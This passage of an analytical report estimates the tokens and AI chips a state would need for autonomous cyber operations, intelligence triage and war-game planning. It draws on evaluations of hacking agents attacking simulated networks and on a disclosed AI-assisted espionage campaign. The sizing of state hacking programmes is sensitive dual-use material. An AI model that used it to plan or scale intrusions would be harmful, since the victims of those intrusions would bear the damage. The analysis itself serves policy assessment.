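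Later results are better. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The news site The Decoder gives 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, but a difference of one means little with so few attempts. The newer Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

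Ten attempts capped at 100 million tokens each use at most a billion tokens. Counting failed attempts, a complete takeover of The Last Ones therefore took an average of at most about 330 million tokens with the April version and 170 million with the newer one. No model has finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

AISI also offers a rule of thumb for other tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens for work that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. The Last Ones needs at least 30 million tokens for 20 hours of human work, or 1.5 million per hour. At that rate, a 40-hour week would take 60 million tokens, far fewer than billions, so the rule is coarse. Mythos Preview needs even fewer tokens per hour of human work on AISI's narrow exercises, which test one skill at a time. With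 a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it solved all six exercises that take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt.

Chinese researchers have tested models that a Chinese agency could run today. For *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight simulated company networks at Fudan University, with 156 computers in all. Each agent started with access to one computer and had up to 500 steps and two hours to spread through the rest. *AgentCyberRange* lists an average "cost" in millions without naming the unit. The unit is almost certainly tokens, since 500 steps that each send about 75,000 tokens come to about 37 million.

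| Model | Tokens per run (millions) | Minutes per run | Average share of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 85 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40 | 92 | 15% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 22 | 90 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 81 | 12% |
| GLM-5.1 | 18 | 111 | 11% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18 | 104 | 6% |

The four Chinese models used about half as many tokens as the American ones and completed fewer tasks. Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 trials, which the team left out of the results. In a separate test, agents had 150 steps to find flaws in public-facing web applications. A run used 7 to 15 million tokens, and the models found 3 to 16 per cent of the flaws.

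These tests suggest planning on 20 to 100 million tokens for one serious attempt at a small network, and a few hundred million for each success. They are a much weaker guide to well-defended targets. AISI's networks have no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. Some of the Fudan networks had antivirus software, decoys and a simulated defender, and even GPT-5.5 completed less than a third of the tasks on those networks.

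### Whether more tokens keep helping

In AISI's tests, success rises slowly with the token budget, which limits the disadvantage of a state with a small fleet. Every doubling adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points for 25 times the tokens, or about 18 points for every tenfold increase.

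On those numbers, a unit with a tenth of the tokens for each attempt would lose 18 points but still have a working programme. A unit with a tenth of the chips could avoid that loss if it can wait, because it can make ten long attempts one after another instead of all at once.

A larger token budget also lets models complete longer tasks. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, twenty times as many, they succeed at the same rate on tasks that take about 14 hours, seven times as long. Around 8 per cent of the tasks in AISI's narrow exercises were solved only when agents had more than 10 million tokens, so a unit that always stopped at 10 million would never learn that its model could do them.

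How far the rise continues depends on the model and the target. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models on 71 of the narrow exercises, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. This uses a generous definition of improvement, a gain of at least one percentage point for a tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The weakest levelled off early, apparently because it couldn't get any further. The strongest, the newer version of Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps, whereas the April version was still gaining at the same limit. The newer version seems to have plateaued because it had few steps left to complete, so its plateau is poor evidence that extra tokens would be useless against a harder network.

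Longer attempts can also waste tokens. AISI and the security company Irregular found that the cost per success first falls and then rises as the token budget grows, because more and more of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes this cost as an important barrier for groups with little money that attack many targets and don't need most of the attacks to succeed. A state that wants to get into one particular ministry has to keep spending after the cost per success starts to rise, but it can afford to.

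Extra tokens only partly make up for a weaker model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power of a stronger one needs about 25 times as much at inference to match it. Beyond some amount of inference computing power, the weaker model stops improving. If the same rate applies to hacking, a state that relies on a clearly inferior model could need many more chips to get the same results, and would fail against some targets however many chips it had.

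However, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve more of the narrow exercises and use fewer output tokens on those they solve. Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, was only modestly better on cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), but developers have released stronger models since June. The token counts here are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for the same tasks.

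### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

The one well-known real case is a Chinese state-linked group's use of Anthropic's models for espionage, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Lohn, the attackers linked about twenty AI models, each with its own purpose. The attacks were unsophisticated and relied on familiar tools, but the models could try many approaches. Lohn considers this dangerous because organisations rely on layers of weak defences, which work less well against an attacker that keeps probing for gaps.

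Lohn gives no count of tokens, requests or working hours, so the case can't be the basis for an estimate of volume, but it does allow a rough check. Twenty agents working without a break at the pace of the Fudan tests would use 5 to 13 billion tokens a day, or about 2 billion if they worked for only a few hours each. The true figure could be higher, because each of the twenty roles may have had many copies running at once, or far lower if the agents spent most of their time waiting.

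The group rented its computing power from an American company, which noticed the campaign and exposed it. The campaign shows that Chinese operators want this kind of tool and can use it, but it doesn't show whether they had enough chips of their own. As of April, Lohn still thought a large AI-driven increase in Chinese intrusions was more hypothetical than real.

### Steps that wait on people and targets

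Other constraints often limit these operations more than chips do. Anthropic has professional reviewers check the most severe flaws before it reports them. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws found. Lohn says some maintainers have stopped paying for bug reports because they receive too many.

This queue slows defenders more than attackers. A state that intends to use a flaw doesn't have to report it or wait for a patch. It may not need many reviewers either, because in a sample of 198 reports, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's own severity rating 89 per cent of the time. It still has to work out which flaws match the systems its targets use, and keep the resulting tools working as those systems change. The searches also need ordinary computers to run the programs under test, which takes time but no AI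 chips.

During an intrusion, an agent often has to wait for scans to finish and for slow machines to answer. To stay hidden, it must also do less than it could. The Fudan agents repeatedly set off decoys and left warnings in the logs, which could expose the whole attack in a real operation. A careful operator would slow the agents down and have a person approve the riskier steps. This caution lowers the number of tokens used per day, though it may raise the number needed for each success.

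### Daily totals for three programmes

The daily total in the table covers three kinds of work. A search campaign is a thousand runs of 3.3 million tokens each, as for OpenBSD. An exploit takes 250 million tokens, midway between Anthropic's two examples. Each network under attack takes 100 million tokens a day, equal to one full-length AISI attempt or four to ten hours of work at the Fudan pace. The split between token types and the price of $6 per million tokens are the same as in the price conversion.

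| | Modest | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search campaigns | 1 a week | 1 a day | 10 a day |
| Exploits built | 2 a week | 2 a day | 20 a day |
| Networks under attack at once | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| **Total tokens a day** | **1 billion** | **9 billion** | **88 billion** |
| Fresh input | 52 million | 440 million | 4.4 billion |
| Output | 21 million | 180 million | 1.8 billion |
| Cost a day | $6,000 | $53,000 | $530,000 |

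The very large programme is meant to be hard to exceed. It would search 3,650 programs a year as thoroughly as Anthropic searched OpenBSD, using slightly more tokens than the estimate for all the Glasswing partners together. It would also attack 500 networks at once, which would take about 170 operators per shift if each could supervise three networks. Even so, it would use 88 billion tokens a day, only 2 to 3 per cent of what Cunningham thinks 16,000 Ascend chips could process.

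The search and exploit figures depend on the conversion from dollars, while the intrusion figure depends mainly on the guess about working hours. If the 500 agents worked around the clock at the fastest Fudan pace, they would use 315 billion tokens a day. Adding searches and exploits at five times their central estimates would bring the very large programme to about 500 billion tokens a day. If every item used only a fifth of its central estimate, the programme would need about 18 billion.

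A state might also search for flaws far more extensively. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who argues that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays to run it, defenders have to use more tokens than attackers. On that view, neither side has a natural stopping point. But an attacker benefits from finding a flaw only if someone can use it before it is patched, and a unit that already has more working exploits than operators to use them gains little from another thousand runs.

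## How many tokens intelligence triage and planning support use

Intelligence triage includes picking out what analysts should see, and translating and summarising collected material. Planning support includes running war games, comparing courses of action and answering a staff's questions. The amount of triage depends on how much material a service collects, while the amount of planning support depends on how many people use the model and how many games they simulate. Hacking agents mostly reread their own earlier steps, which takes little computation, but almost everything the model reads in triage is new and so takes more.

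China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wants AI to help with intelligence triage and planning. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes PLA interest in systems that process vast volumes of open-source data for strategic decisions. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, PLA experts hope to use DeepSeek's models throughout command and intelligence work, though some military researchers doubt that the models are reliable enough.

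### Text

For triage, the basic calculation is:

tokens per day = items per day × tokens per item

Intelligence services don't publish how much they collect, but some of their open sources have a known size. Foreign analysts already read the PLA's procurement website, which publishes around 25,000 notices a day, according to the Jamestown Foundation. If the average notice is 4,000 tokens long, reading every notice with a model would take 100 million input tokens a day. If every notice also had one large attachment, the total would be 725 million, using a rough figure of 25,000 tokens per large document from The Blaze, an American news site.

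Intercepted messages are shorter and far more numerous. If a service collects 10 million a day and the model reads 500 tokens for each, including some context about the sender, the model reads 5 billion tokens a day. The 10 million is an assumption, and a large service might collect ten times as many.

The model writes little in this work, perhaps a short label for most items and a summary for a few. Translation requires much more output, because a translation is about as long as the original. At the central rates for Chinese chips, an output token takes ten times as much chip time as a fresh input token, so translating all 10 million messages would take about eleven times as much chip time as only reading them. An intelligence service can avoid most of this extra chip time by having the model read each message in its original language and translate only the ones it flags.

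Analysts add to the load when they search archives to answer a new question. Rereading a year of these messages would take 1.8 trillion tokens. But few such searches are urgent, and spreading this one over 100 days would add 18 billion tokens a day.

### Images and video

A model that accepts images divides each one into patches and converts the patches into tokens. The number of tokens depends on the model and the image's resolution. Reasonable assumptions are 1,000 tokens for a detailed still image and 250 for a frame of video.

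At that rate, satellite images take a manageable number of tokens. With each pixel covering half a metre, an image 30,000 pixels wide and 30,000 high shows 225 square kilometres. Cut into 900 tiles, it takes 900,000 tokens. Covering an area the size of Taiwan once a day would take 160 such images, or 144 million tokens a day, which is not much more than the procurement notices take.

Video needs far more tokens because cameras can record continuously. One drone camera running all day, sampled at one frame a second, produces 86,400 frames, or 21.6 million tokens. That is about 75 times the 290,000 or so tokens in a transcript of someone talking for the same 24 hours. Five cameras produce as many tokens in a day as the whole procurement website contains, and a thousand produce 21.6 billion, more than 200 times as many as the website. At 30 frames a second, the thousand cameras would produce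 648 billion tokens a day.

Most of those frames are nearly identical, and armed forces had a way to search them that took less computing long before today's language models. In *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer recalls that analysts used to spend sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Project Maven, which began in 2017, used image-recognition models to alert analysts when an object of interest appeared. Such models are tiny compared with a frontier model.

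### Filtering in stages

The same method works for text. A small model reads everything and discards most of it, and the frontier model reads only the rest. Recorded Future (2025), an intelligence company, judges that the PLA and China's defence industry are probably prioritising models adapted to intelligence tasks, which would suit the first stage. An opinion article in Washington Technology (2026) similarly recommends that American forces send each query to the cheapest model that can handle it.

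The table shows how many tokens the frontier model would have to read. The last column gives the combined work of the small and frontier models as a share of the work without a filter, assuming that work per token is proportional to active parameters. The calculation uses an assumed 1 billion active parameters for the small model and 104 billion for the frontier model, like Kimi K3.

| Share passed to the frontier model | 25,000 notices | 10 million messages | 1,000 video feeds | Total work |
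|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 100 million | 5 billion | 21.6 billion | 100% |
| 10% | 10 million | 500 million | 2.2 billion | 11% |
| 1% | 1 million | 50 million | 216 million | 2% |

When 1 per cent of the material passes the filter, the small model uses about as much computation as the large one, so discarding more would save little. A stronger filter would use more computation. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, the total would be 23 per cent of the unfiltered amount if a tenth of the material passes and 14 per cent if a hundredth does.

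Filtering also loses some important messages. Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million messages matter, and the small model passes on 100,000 messages, including 900 of the important ones. If the frontier model then recognises 95 per cent of those 900 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,100, analysts receive about 1,850 messages, including 855 that matter, and never see the other 145 important ones.

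If the frontier model read all 10 million messages with the same error rates, it would find 950 of the important ones but also raise about 100,000 false alarms. If each analyst can check 200 messages a day, the service would need about 500 analysts, compared with about nine for the filtered version. These error rates are invented, and a real second stage would remove fewer false alarms because two models trained on similar text would tend to make the same mistakes. Even a service with plenty of chips would have a reason to filter, because it has to limit how many messages reach its analysts.

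### Staff questions and war games

The number of planners is easier to estimate than the volume of intercepted messages, and it need not be large. CSET reports that a 20-person team in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, planning and targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The team did this in a demonstration, which is easier than doing it in a war, and someone still has to check the results, so a whole army may not be able to cut its staff that much.

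A staff officer's question might take 10,000 tokens: 5,000 of repeated text from earlier in the conversation, 4,500 of new documents and 500 of output. An officer who asked 20 questions a day would use 200,000 tokens, and a staff of 10,000 asking at that rate would use 2 billion tokens a day.

War games need a separate calculation. The US Army War College already uses language models to create detailed scenarios (War Room, 2026), but having the model play the game is more demanding. A game with four roles and ten turns, for example, requires 40 calls to the model. If the background takes 20,000 tokens and each role adds a 1,000-token move to the record every turn, the average call has about 38,000 tokens of input. If each call also produces 4,000 tokens of output, including the reasoning and the move, one game takes about 1.7 million tokens. Roughly four fifths of these are repeated input,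 about 144,000 are fresh input, and 160,000 are output.

A thousand such games a day, enough to play 20 courses of action 50 times each, would take 1.7 billion tokens, slightly less than the questions from 10,000 staff. More runs would give a steadier average, but they can't correct any errors in how the model predicts an enemy's behavior.

### The claim of 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds

Planning could be far faster than this if a Chinese claim is right. In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a system based on a DeepSeek model had handled 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Only secondary reports of the announcement are available, and they disagree about what the system did.

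A Reuters report in the Taipei Times says that the Chinese university's DeepSeek-based system could "assess" the scenarios, and that a conventional team of planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. But GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough* (2025), which relays the university's website, describes the automatic generation of scenarios, and the headline of Global Times' *Chinese university unveils new DeepSeek-based simulated military scenario generator* (2025) also calls the system a generator. Generating a scenario means setting out the terrain, the forces and the sequence of events. It is much harder to assess one, which requires working out who would win and why.

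The human comparison is also suspicious. A team that worked through 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours would spend about 17 seconds on each, far too little to assess a battle. The 48 hours is more plausibly the time it takes to prepare a single scenario by hand.

The claimed speed is 208 scenarios a second. The computing power this requires depends on how much text the model writes for each one:

| What the model does | Output tokens a second | Chips at 1,000 tokens a second each | Chips at 200 |
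|---|---|---|---|
| Writes one 2,000-token template, which ordinary software varies | 42 | 1 | 1 |
| Writes 10 tokens of settings per scenario | 2,100 | 2 | 10 |
| Writes a 1,000-token description per scenario | 208,000 | 208 | 1,040 |
| Plays the four-role game to the end | 33 million | 33,000 | 167,000 |

The first two rows ignore the minimum installation, which would be larger. A university team is very unlikely to have had tens of thousands of chips for a demonstration, so the system almost certainly did not reason through each battle at length. It probably varied a template. If four settings, such as weather, terrain, force size and starting position, each have ten possible values, they give 10,000 combinations, which an ordinary computer can list in a fraction of a second.

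The few details reported about the method fit that reading. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, the scenarios draw on a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about the battlefield. GMT8 Press reports that the team and its partners built a simulation system based on AFSIM, an American military simulation framework. Such conventional software can calculate the outcome of a scenario without a language model. The claim is therefore weak evidence about planning ability, and it gives no reason to expect a large demand for AI chips.

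### What American military users consume

The Pentagon uses language models widely and has released some figures that help check these estimates. The most useful are for Maven during the 38-day air war against Iran in 2026. A Pentagon spokesperson said that daily use reached about 20 billion tokens "at one point", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. This was a peak, although TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (2026) reports it as the daily rate for the whole war.

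The spokesperson also said that peak daily use had risen by 4,425 per cent, which implies an earlier peak of about 440 million tokens. In May, Stanley told Congress that Maven had over 50,000 users, so use on the busiest day averaged at most 400,000 tokens per user. The average among people who logged in that day must have been higher, since some accounts were surely idle. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system had more than 100,000 users by September.

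Maven supports both triage and planning by analysing video and satellite imagery, searching intelligence reports, and drafting summaries and possible courses of action. However, older image-recognition models may do much of the visual work, which the token count would not include. The 20 billion tokens are therefore a good indication of what a busy military uses when it already filters its images, but not of what a frontier model would need to process all the video itself.

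Everyday office use takes far fewer tokens per person. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chat service, opened in December 2025. By late May it had 1.3 million users, who had sent 57 million prompts, uploaded 6.9 million documents and run 870,000 agent sessions, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That averages about 350,000 prompts, 42,000 documents and 5,300 agent sessions a day. If a prompt takes 1,000 tokens, a document 25,000 and an agent session 100,000, the service uses 1.9 billion tokens a day, or about 1,500 per user. Documents account for more than half of the total.

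Usage has grown since then, but officials' figures conflict. In June the Pentagon's technology chief said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September another official said that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil but only about half a million used it nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). The headline *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives an even higher number from the same week. Half a million is the best figure for regular users because it is the only one that separates them from people who have merely tried the service.

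It is unclear how many tokens those regular users consume. The US Army gave employees at least 200,000 tokens a month on a different service, Ask Sage, and automatically added more when employees ran out, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens*. The minimum works out to about 9,000 tokens per working day, or 4.5 billion a day for half a million people. A heavy commercial user can reach 250,000 a day, according to Breaking Defense, and at that rate the same half a million people would use 125 billion.

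The Army's supply of tokens ran out by mid-June. The annual package that Wired describes held only 100 million tokens, enough to give 42 people the basic allotment for a year. The Army had bought too few tokens, so the shortage is weak evidence of enormous military demand or of how many chips the work required.

The Pentagon's complaints about computing power deserve more weight. Stanley said in September that the department lacked capacity and wanted models sized to their tasks to reduce the cost of inference. Another official, James Mazol, called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges. The Pentagon is short of capacity partly because it wants to serve about three million people. Mazol also stressed that it needs secure data centres, since it cannot train models on classified data in commercial ones. A state with a few thousand users and no plan to train a model would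 avoid most of these problems, but it would still need secure buildings.

### Low, central and high daily totals

The low case describes a small service with a modest planning staff. The central case is a serious national programme that filters what it collects. The high case is deliberately wasteful. The frontier model reads every one of 100 million messages, and each of 100,000 planners uses as many tokens every day as the average Maven user did on the busiest day of the war. In all three cases, triage output adds tokens equal to 5 per cent of the input.

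| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages collected a day | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Share the frontier model reads | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Video feeds | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share the frontier model reads | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Satellite images, all read | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Planning staff | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Tokens per person a day | 50,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
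| Full war games a day | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Triage tokens a day | 90 million | 0.9 billion | 77 billion |
| Planning tokens a day | 67 million | 3.7 billion | 57 billion |
| **Total tokens a day** | **160 million** | **4.6 billion** | **130 billion** |
| Fresh input | 110 million | 1.9 billion | 92 billion |
| Output | 8 million | 300 million | 7.3 billion |

The central total falls between Maven's earlier peak of 440 million tokens and its wartime peak of 20 billion. The high total is more than six times the wartime peak. It is also about 800 times the low total, mostly because the cases assume programmes of very different sizes. For a programme of known size, the largest uncertainty in triage is the share of material that passes the filter.

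Agents could raise the planning figures. American personnel had created 100,000 of them on GenAI.mil by April, though most of these probably do light office work. If 10,000 planners each ran one agent for an hour a day, and the agents used tokens as fast as the hacking agents in the Fudan tests, they would use 100 to 260 billion tokens daily. Most of that would be repeated text. With the same split between token types as in the cyber estimates, at most 13 billion tokens would be fresh input and 5 billion output, both below the high case.

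Of these tasks, only unfiltered video could far exceed the high case. If the frontier model read every frame from 10,000 cameras at 30 frames a second, it would need 6.5 trillion fresh input tokens a day, more than Cunningham's estimate of what 16,000 Ascend chips can process even when much of the input is repeated. Sampling one frame a second cuts this by a factor of 30, and using a small detector to pass on only a tenth of those frames reduces it to 22 billion tokens a day. A military service can accept that loss of detail when it watches a road or a harbour. Camera surveillance of a whole population, however, would involve far more than 10,000 feeds.

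## From tokens to chips in three worked estimates

With separate rates for input and output, the fleet formula has two terms:

chips = (fresh input per day ÷ input rate + output per day ÷ output rate) ÷ (86,400 × utilisation)

The rates are in tokens per second per chip, and the formula leaves out repeated input. A planner then adds spares and checks that no site has fewer chips than the minimum installation.

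A chip that can produce 400 tokens a second delivers 10.4 million tokens a day at 30 per cent utilisation. A service that generates 10 billion output tokens a day therefore needs about 965 such chips, or about 1,160 with 20 per cent spares. A trillion output tokens a day would need about 96,000 chips before spares. The largest hacking, triage and planning programmes described so far generate about 9 billion tokens a day in total.

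### Utilisation in a small secret fleet

Large commercial fleets are busy much of the time. ChinaTalk puts utilisation at 40 to 70 per cent for inference chips in service, with 55 per cent as its central estimate. *MOLT* (2026), a paper on sharing chip memory, reports that one serving platform has a default target of 60 per cent. *Taming the Chaos* (2025) describes software that ByteDance uses to manage tens of thousands of chips. The chips doing decode were busy 82 to 86 per cent of the time, but that measure counts a chip as busy even if most of its cores are idle. Core activity was only 53 to 62 per cent.

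Small fleets have lower utilisation because they have fewer users to even out the load. *ROSE* (2026) examines a Microsoft traffic record in which the busiest minute had 1.7 times as many requests as the day's average minute, so a fleet sized for that peak could average at most 59 per cent utilisation. *ROSE* also replayed a day of real traffic on eight Nvidia H800 chips and found average utilisation of 18.9 per cent.

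The closest commercial parallel to a set of small government services comes from the Chinese company Ant Group. In *ModelLess*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied about 1,000 little-used AI services that occupied some 4,000 Nvidia H20 chips. About 3,000 of those chips had no real traffic because the company kept their services ready for tests or as fallbacks. On 1,100 of the others, putting a service to sleep after 60 seconds without a request would have freed 47.8 per cent of chip time. Across all 4,000 or so chips, only about 14 per cent of chip time was in use or within a minute of use. The team chose these services because they had little traffic, so 14 per cent is a pessimistic guide.

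A secret unit has some of the same problems. Its analysts mostly work the same hours, and it can't sell idle time to outside customers or borrow their chips when demand is high. DeepSeek, by contrast, moves chips to research and training at night. According to figures reposted by Atlas Cloud, a cloud provider, DeepSeek used an average of 227 eight-chip servers over one day in February 2025, which was 82 per cent of its peak of 278.

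But a secret unit also has work that can wait. Searches for software flaws and old messages can run overnight on chips that analysts use by day. Switching models can be quick. Shi and colleagues woke a large sleeping model in about four seconds, while a cold start took more than four minutes. The estimates below use 30 per cent, roughly half the commercial figure, and the sensitivity analysis tries 10 to 60 per cent.

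Low utilisation often means that chips are running half-empty batches, rather than that they are switched off. In Alauda's test on 16 Ascend chips, output fell from 231 to 94 tokens a second when open requests fell from 32 to 8, with all 16 chips still running. The low rates for Chinese chips come from lightly loaded installations like this one, so applying 30 per cent utilisation to them counts some of the idle capacity twice.

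### Fleets for the three uses

The central rates for a large model on Chinese chips are 2,000 fresh input tokens or 200 output tokens a second per chip. At 30 per cent utilisation, one chip can process 52 million input tokens or generate 5.2 million output tokens a day. In the central planning case, staff questions and war games use 1.04 billion fresh input tokens and 260 million output tokens a day, which requires 20 chips for input and 50 for output. Triage uses 860 million input tokens and 43 million output tokens, which requires 17 chips for input and 8 for output. The large hacking programme uses 440 million input tokens and 180 million output tokens, which requires about 8 chips for input and 35 for output.

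The table starts with these workloads and adds the other requirements one at a time. From the fifth row on, each row includes everything above it. The low, central and high columns use the cases of the same name for triage and planning, and the modest, large and very large programmes, respectively, for hacking.

| Chips (128 GB packages) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 5 | 43 | 430 |
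| Intelligence triage | 3 | 25 | 2,110 |
| Planning support | 1 | 70 | 1,070 |
| **Workload alone** | **9** | **138** | **3,610** |
| With at least 32 chips for each use | 96 | 145 | 3,610 |
| With a wartime reserve | 96 | 346 | 3,610 |
| With 20% spares | 115 | 415 | 4,340 |
| With a backup site | 115 | 830 | 8,670 |
| With further separate networks | 115 | 1,230 | 10,700 |
| **With chips for adapting the model** | **180** | **1,610** | **11,400** |

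Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and needs at least 32 chips to hold them at one byte each. This minimum determines the size of the low fleet, whose workload would occupy only nine chips if they could hold the model. A small unit may also get only the low rates, because it has too few requests to fill a batch. The modest hacking programme would then need 47 chips instead of 32, and a careful planner would install two copies of the model.

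DeepSeek's February 2025 figures provide a check. In 24 hours the company processed 266 billion fresh input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, using at most 2,224 H800s. For that load, the formula with the central assumptions gives about 37,500 chips, 17 times as many. DeepSeek's models had 37 billion active weights to K3's 104 billion, which accounts for a factor of 2.8. DeepSeek's higher utilisation accounts for another factor of 2.7. It also sent each reply at only 20 to 22 tokens a second, which allowed larger batches and probably doubled the output per chip. Together these differences explain most of the gap. A well-run state service with a smaller model could therefore run on far fewer chips than the table gives.

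### Separate networks, backups and war

Classified networks have no connection to the outside world and often none to each other, so each network that needs the model must have its own copy, even if it rarely uses it. The central fleet includes ten such networks in addition to the three main services, perhaps for regional commands and smaller agencies, and the high fleet includes fifty. These counts are guesses, since China doesn't publish a list of its classified networks. Each network has five full servers with 40 chips in total, of which 32 run the model and 8 are spares.

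Splitting up a fleet also wastes capacity when every network is busy, because chips that are briefly idle on one network can't handle a surge on another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *inference-fleet-sim*, simulated a service that had to begin nearly every reply within half a second. It needed 4 chips to handle 25 requests a second but only 23 to handle 400. Sixteen isolated networks handling 25 requests a second each would therefore need 64 chips, compared with 23 for one shared network.

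Long jobs make this worse. In another simulation, 24 H100s handled a mix of short requests and agent tasks lasting up to five minutes. The chips were only about 30 per cent busy, yet the slowest one per cent of requests waited more than a second for a reply to begin. Adding one chip and giving the short requests their own group of chips fixed the problem. The agent workload was synthetic, so the exact numbers matter less than the remedy, which is that analysts' questions should not share a queue with hacking agents.

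Collection and planning both increase in wartime, so the central fleet allows for five times the peacetime load. That would bring triage and planning to 23 billion tokens a day, slightly more than the Pentagon's Maven system used at its peak in the Iran war. A service at war can use its chips more fully by postponing archive searches and accepting slower replies. If utilisation rises from 30 to 60 per cent, five times the load needs only 2.5 times as many chips. The low fleet needs no reserve because the minimum installation has plenty of spare capacity, and the high case already assumes wartime use.

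Spares cover chips that are under repair. Chen and colleagues divide the number of servers a service needs by the share that is working:

share working = 1 ÷ (1 + failures per server per day × days to repair)

A server that fails every 100 days and takes two days to repair works 98 per cent of the time. The simulator also adds an extra 5 per cent, following an industry rule. Repairs on a secret network could take much longer, because the technician needs a clearance and parts must pass inspection. If each repair took 20 days, the server would work 83 per cent of the time and the operator would need 20 per cent more servers, the allowance in the table. Software can also crash. Yu needed several minutes to restart a model on Ascend chips, so a site with only one copy would lose service during each restart.

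A backup site doubles the main fleet. It could also serve as the wartime reserve, which would save about 480 chips in the central case, but the state would lose that reserve if an enemy destroyed either site.

### Adapting the model to the state's own data

A state may want to train the model further on its own reports, codes and procedures. *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a July report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of both DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's 910C chips. The team retrained all the weights to improve the models at operations research, the mathematics of scheduling, transport and supply, which is also useful for military planning. Average scores rose from 70 to 77 per cent for V4-Pro and from 61 to 72 per cent for V4-Flash.

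One of the longer V4-Flash runs used 128 devices with 64 GB each, which is 64 two-die packages. It took 800 steps, each with 128 texts of up to 8,192 tokens, or at most 839 million tokens in total. That is 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations by the usual rule of six per active weight per token. A 910C performs about 750 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, half its eight-bit speed. The team reached 34 per cent of the theoretical maximum when training V4-Pro. At that efficiency, 64 packages would finish the V4-Flash run in a little over an hour.

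V4-Pro needs more chips, mainly for their memory. Ordinary training uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight to store the weights, the corrections to them and the running averages that guide those corrections. For 1.6 trillion weights that is 26 terabytes, which fits in the 49 terabytes of one CloudMatrix384, Huawei's 384-chip system. Li and colleagues saved space by moving some of this data to the servers' ordinary memory.

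A single CloudMatrix384 could train V4-Pro on 100 billion tokens in about three and a half days, or ten at the 12 per cent efficiency the team started from. Those tokens are equivalent to 200 million intercepted messages of 500 tokens each.

Reinforcement learning takes longer. The model practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. If a hacking model made 100,000 practice attempts at 20 million tokens each, with mostly repeated input as in the Fudan tests, generating the attempts would occupy 384 chips for about seven and a half days at the central rates. Updating the weights would take additional time. Li and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later work.

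The central fleet includes one CloudMatrix384 for adapting the model, the high fleet has two, and the low fleet has 64 chips that can adapt a smaller model. A state could do without these chips by using its backup site for a week or two in peacetime, if the chips there have fast enough links. Preparing the data is likely to be harder than finding the chips. When the Shenzhen team increased its training examples from 10,000 to 50,000, scores fell on three of four tests. Scores rose on all four when the team corrected errors in the 10,000 and added a short modelling checklist to the answers.

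### Power and cost of the central fleet

The central fleet of about 1,600 chips would be a small data centre. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) puts the power needed for one Nvidia B200 at about 2.17 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other overhead. If a Huawei chip needs as much, the fleet would draw about 3.5 megawatts. Running at full power all year, it would use about 31 gigawatt-hours, which costs about $3 million at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

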